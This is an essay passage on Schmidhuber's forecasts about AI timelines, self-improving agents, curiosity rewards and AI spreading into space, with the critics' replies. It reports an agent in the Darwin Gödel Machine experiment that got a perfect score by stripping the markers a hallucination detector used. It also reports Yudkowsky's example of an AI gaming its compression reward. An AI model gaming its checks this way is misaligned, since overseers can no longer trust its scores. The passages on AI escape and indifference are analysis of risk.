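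Paul Christiano asked why the rate of innovation should be constant when the number of people working on hard technical problems was growing exponentially. His first guess was that research output doubles about every 15 years. For innovations to stay evenly spaced, their difficulty would have to double just as fast, which would be quite a coincidence. He suspected that past innovations look evenly spaced because people judge the size of each one against the research of its time. If Burfoot's rate doubles every 15 years from 2011, the three to seven innovations arrive between about 2043 and 2059, so the timeline depends far more on the disagreement about growth than on the number of innovations.

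Burfoot also said he would expect human-level AI within five years of a program not explicitly designed for chess defeating a human chess master. DeepMind's AlphaZero arguably reached this milestone in 2017. It learned chess, shogi and Go with the same algorithm, starting from the rules, and beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Human-level AI did not follow by 2022. Burfoot could fairly object that AlphaZero was designed for board games, though that would make his milestone less clear than it seemed.

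His other test was a compressor for pictures of Manhattan streets. A good compressor contains a statistical model of its subject, so feeding random bits into the decompressor should produce new street scenes, and he wanted them to be realistic enough to fool people. In 2011 this seemed to him "impossibly distant". Image generators could do it by the mid-2020s, although their developers had not followed his proposal to search for the shortest description of a picture database. It happened sooner than he expected, and his forecast of human-level AI may have been too late for the same reason.

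### Testing instead of proof

The best-known recent systems named after the Gödel machine have no proof searcher. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent edits its own code, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks and archives those that still work, so that later versions can be built from them. The agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agent improved its tools and working methods, but the language model stayed the same.

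Schmidhuber co-wrote *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) with Wang, Piękos and other colleagues. They point out that the agent with the best score doesn't always have the best descendants, so their system judges an agent by the scores of all the versions that descend from it. On 60 SWE-bench tasks it raised the score from 40 to 56.7 percent, while the Darwin method reached 53.3 percent and used more than twice as much computing time. They show that, under certain assumptions, knowing this measure exactly would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine's choices, but in practice they have to estimate it from tests.

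An agent can also raise its score by exploiting the test. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tasked the Darwin system with stopping its agents from falsely reporting that they had used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no automatic check that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. They construct a program that runs the check on itself, then behaves badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. Adding randomness to the check does not help. A Gödel machine avoids the contradiction by missing improvements it cannot prove, and its search may never end. Limiting the length of the tests and the number of candidates makes a reliable check possible, but only for the test score. They also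 construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while true performance falls. This doesn't show that such a decline is common, but a rising benchmark score cannot rule it out.

The Darwin and Huxley systems are much closer to useful self-improvement than anything Schmidhuber had in 2011. But people still supply the language model and the test tasks, and neither system has produced the rise to superhuman intelligence within hours or days that Kruel asked about.

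## Schmidhuber's wider view of AI and humanity, 2007 to 2026

In papers from 2007, Schmidhuber suggested that history might converge around 2040. He later forecast that AIs will spread through the galaxy and lose interest in humans. He told Kruel neither of these things in the interview, though people often read both into it.

### A date from the gaps in history

*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* starts with computing. Wilhelm Schickard built the first mechanical calculator in 1623. Charles Babbage designed a program-controlled computer about two centuries later, Gödel, Turing and Zuse laid the foundations of modern computing a century after that, and Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web in 1990, after another half-century. Each gap is about half as long as the one before, so the next revolution was due in 2015. If the gaps keep halving, all the later ones (12.5 years,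 6.25 years and so on) add up to 25 years, and the series ends in 2040, which Schmidhuber calls the Omega point.

He then fits the rest of human history to the same pattern, counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years:

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Some of the events he lists |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture |
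| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing |
| 32 | 520 BC | Greek science, major Asian religions |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, Western printing, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, the Web |

He allows each date an error of not much more than 10 percent, which for 1400 is about 64 years either way. But the entry for 1400 includes both the Mongol Empire, which was at its largest in the late 1200s, and the Reformation, which began in 1517. An entry that covers events more than two centuries apart was bound to include something close to 1400.

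Schmidhuber (2007) continues the list into the future in *2006*, a paper for a conference on AI's fiftieth anniversary. He predicts that around 2020 many computers will have more raw power than a human brain. For about 2030, he only asks whether practical Gödel machines will start a "runaway evolution of continually self-improving superminds". He predicts more firmly that by 2031 fairly general problem-solvers will outdo most or all humans in many commercially interesting fields. He calls this prediction trivial because so many experts agree with it. It already looks right for much of programming.

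Schmidhuber also raised the best objection to his own method. A historian in 1525 could have noted the printing press in about 1444, the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and concluded that history would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber suggests that people may give equal amounts of memory to longer and longer stretches of the past. If a history book has one chapter on the period from one to two lifetimes ago, one on two to four and one on four to eight, the chapters closer to the present will cover shorter periods whatever happened. This is more likely than a law of history, because it also explains why the historian of 1525 would have got a date so close to 1525. Schmidhuber adds that he was born in 1963, would very much like to see the Omega point and should perhaps not expect to live long past 2040, so he may have picked the patterns that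 suited him.

He kept both the date and the doubts in a 2012 update for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a book edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. There he compares a person predicting humanity's future to a neuron predicting what its brain will do. He also writes that after 10,000 years of civilization, being wrong by a few decades would not matter much. An error of that size would be very important to anyone trying to make AI safe before it arrives.

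The book printed two critical replies to Schmidhuber (2012). Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, did not dispute that Schmidhuber's neural networks won competitions, but he saw no reason why reading handwriting would help close the gap between machines and squirrels or toddlers. He wanted to see a robot look at a picture of a toy crane and build the crane from Meccano parts. In his view, Schmidhuber had defined intelligence as a problem about streams of numbers, which left out most of what makes such a task hard.

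Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello accused Schmidhuber of choosing breakthroughs to suit the kind of AI he worked on. They also argued that faster computers do not help without the right programs, and that the old effort to build a machine that writes programs from a description was "wholly and embarrassingly stalled". They promised to take notice when a computer could debate them in real time without sounding idiotic. Language models now write programs and hold debates, and they are neural networks, the approach these critics thought least promising. But the critics were right to reject Schmidhuber's inference, since nobody could have learned that neural networks would work from the dates of the steam engine and the printing press.

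### Curiosity as a goal

The update also describes how Schmidhuber's curious agents earn their reward for compression progress. Such an agent has a model that stores its observations as compactly as it can, and another part that chooses actions. When the model learns a regularity and needs less space, the part that chooses actions gets a reward:

reward = bits the old model needs for the history − bits the improved model needs for the same history

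Suppose the agent has films of falling apples that take up 1,000,000 bits. It then discovers that the apples all accelerate at the same rate, and using this rule reduces the films to 300,000 bits. The agent gets a one-time reward of 700,000 for the bits saved. More films of falling apples bring no further reward, and neither does random noise, because no rule can compress it. In his chapter in the Eden volume, Schmidhuber calls these sudden savings "wow effects" and describes the agents as simple artificial scientists or artists. The mathematically optimal versions needed far too much computation to run, and the practical ones worked only in limited settings.

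A curious agent chooses its own projects, unlike the machines in Schmidhuber's argument about friendliness, whose users pick the goals. In his 2012 reply to Chalmers, he accepted that the goals such agents set themselves may sometimes conflict with human ones. A conflict could therefore arise even if every user meant well.

According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, Schmidhuber gave a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit proposing compression progress as the best and most moral utility function for an AI. He expected it to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky contributed heavily to Arbital, so this is largely an opponent's account. Schmidhuber's papers mostly use the idea to explain curiosity and creativity, without calling it a moral goal.

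Yudkowsky objected in the question session that the AI could get the reward much more easily. It could build a device that encrypts a very regular stream, such as a billion zeros, with a random secret key. The result looks like noise, so the AI needs about a billion bits to store it. When the device reveals the key, the AI can compress the whole stream to the key and a short instruction, which saves almost a billion bits. The device can then start again with a new key. No law of physics would yield as much reward, and the AI would not need art or people.

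A defender could answer that the reward is for the agent's own learning. After a few rounds the improved model would already know how to decrypt the stream once the key appears, so it would do no better than the old model and the agent would earn no further reward from it. That may defeat this device, but it does not save the proposal, because the agent could keep inventing new kinds of puzzle, and nothing in the formula favours puzzles that matter to people. According to Arbital, such cases are easy to miss because people searching for ways to satisfy a goal tend to think only of normal and desirable ones.

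Some AGI researchers had noticed the problem before Kruel's interview. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits the researcher Rayhawk with pointing out that some things are interesting by Schmidhuber's measure but not to humans. Looks adds that people like their rewards spread out so that they don't tire of them too soon, and that this preference often outweighs their wish to learn.

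Yudkowsky (2011) argues in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* that no simple principle captures what people value. The paper appeared in that year's AGI conference proceedings, which Schmidhuber edited with Looks and Kristinn Thórisson. So Schmidhuber probably knew SIAI's position on simple goals around the time he answered Kruel.

### Leaving for space

In June 2017 Schmidhuber gave a keynote at the AI for Good Global Summit, a United Nations event in Geneva. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports that he had no doubt AI would match human intelligence within the next few decades and surpass it very soon afterwards. He predicted that such AIs would set their own goals and notice that most resources are in space rather than in the biosphere. They would begin to expand this century, travelling by radio at the speed of light, and would cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years.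 "We are not going to stay the crown of creation", he said, but he thought people could find beauty in being part of the process.

He was right about the resources. Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the sun's light, and nearly all the rest goes into space. The schedule is more demanding than it sounds, because an AI can travel by radio only to a place that already has a receiver, and robots would have to get there first to build one. The far edge of the galaxy is roughly 75,000 light-years away, so to reach it in 300,000 years the robots would have to average a quarter of the speed of light, including the time they spent building.

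organism.earth's *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated transcript of another talk, gives the same forecast in more detail. Schmidhuber expects AIs to work mainly on human problems in the near future. Later, "self-driven" AIs, which he also calls artificial scientists, will go where the matter and energy are and build self-replicating robot factories. From the solar system they will spread to the galaxy and then to the rest of the visible universe.

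### Whether indifference is safe

In a 2017 interview with BCG, a consulting firm, Schmidhuber explained why he did not fear superintelligent AIs. Politicians are mostly interested in other politicians, he said, and frogs in other frogs, so these AIs will be mostly interested in each other. He added that people are smarter than ants but do not try to kill them all, and that the world's ants still weigh about as much as its people.

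SIAI saw this indifference as the danger, because an AI might still have a use for the resources people live on. The comparison with ants doesn't remove this worry, since builders pour concrete over ants without hating them. Ants do well because there are thousands of species and many of them live where people have no plans to build. Frogs and other amphibians have done worse, with about two in five species at risk of extinction, most often because people have taken over their habitat for other uses.

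Schmidhuber's remarks about space are a better defence. If nearly everything an AI wants is elsewhere, it has little reason to fight over one small planet. But a self-improving AI would start on Earth, and its first factories and rockets would need Earth's materials and power, so leaving people alone would hinder it most at this stage. Competition would make restraint harder, because an AI that held back might fall behind one that did not, and Schmidhuber himself expected the AIs best at multiplying to dominate.

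Schmidhuber said in his 2017 keynote that the sun's unused light would not stay unused. Machines that later collected all of it would leave Earth dark and frozen, unless they gave up only half a billionth of their supply. An AI that cared about people even slightly would probably do so, but one that did not care at all would have no reason to. Human survival therefore depends on giving the AI at least a little concern for people, which is a much weaker version of what SIAI wanted.

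Schmidhuber seems to have a second argument, in which the machines do care. According to VoiceRank's description of a podcast interview, he dismisses fears of conflict because AI scientists will be fascinated by their own origins and will want to protect life. This fits poorly with the claim that they will mostly be interested in each other, and with his theory of curiosity, in which an agent gets no further reward from a subject once it has learned everything it can about it. Fascination can also lead to harm, as when biology students dissect frogs.

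LessWrong readers have argued about whether Schmidhuber's position amounts to support for omnicide, the killing of all people. One commenter conceded that his remark about smarter and more complex beings would imply this only if such beings took control of the future and if losing control was soon fatal to humans. The commenter thought both assumptions were probably true and concluded that Schmidhuber's position pointed strongly towards extinction, but allowed that Schmidhuber might reject either one.

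His keynote leaves little doubt that he accepts the loss of control, so the disagreement is about whether people would survive it. He predicts that people will be left in peace, so it is unfair to say that he supports killing anyone. He can fairly be criticized for giving weak reasons for this prediction, since everyone's life may depend on it.

The same commenter wanted to keep AI limited and simple for as long as possible and to create digital humans, who could grow beyond the limits of biology while keeping their humanity. Another reader asked how this plan differed from merging with AI, which the commenter opposed, and why the plan would be safer.

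### Cheap AI for everyone

Schmidhuber has also argued that companies have strong commercial reasons to build AIs that their users like. This is true as long as people are the customers, although people can like a product that is bad for them. That incentive would not protect people from the self-driven AIs in his longer-term forecast, which would have nothing to sell to humans.

He has also compared AI with hydrogen bombs, which could already destroy civilization without AI. The danger from these bombs does not make AI safer.

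The most recent of these statements with a recognizable date is *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, probably from 2025. In it, he predicts that an AI data centre worth $500 billion today will be worth $50 billion in five years and $5 billion in ten. The $500 billion figure matches Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. He concludes that a few big companies will not control AI, because everyone will own cheap, powerful and transparent AI that improves their lives.

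Schmidhuber predicts that computing will become 100 times cheaper per decade. In 2007 he expected computers to get about 1,000 times faster per decade for the same money, and in 2012 he gave a range of 100 to 1,000. Over 25 years, the higher rate would yield about 300 times as much computing power for the same money as the lower one. Cheaper hardware also helps the big companies, which could still spend $500 billion and get 100 times as much computing power.

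In 2011 he thought nobody could keep all AIs friendly because AI would spread to many users with different goals. By the time of this later interview, he presented the same spread as good news, though he had not found a way to stop some of those users from choosing dangerous goals. In *While the world is discovering ChatGPT*, Media Marketing's undated report of a talk, he still describes humanity as perhaps only the beginning of the evolution of intelligence, and still denies that this has to mean the end of people.
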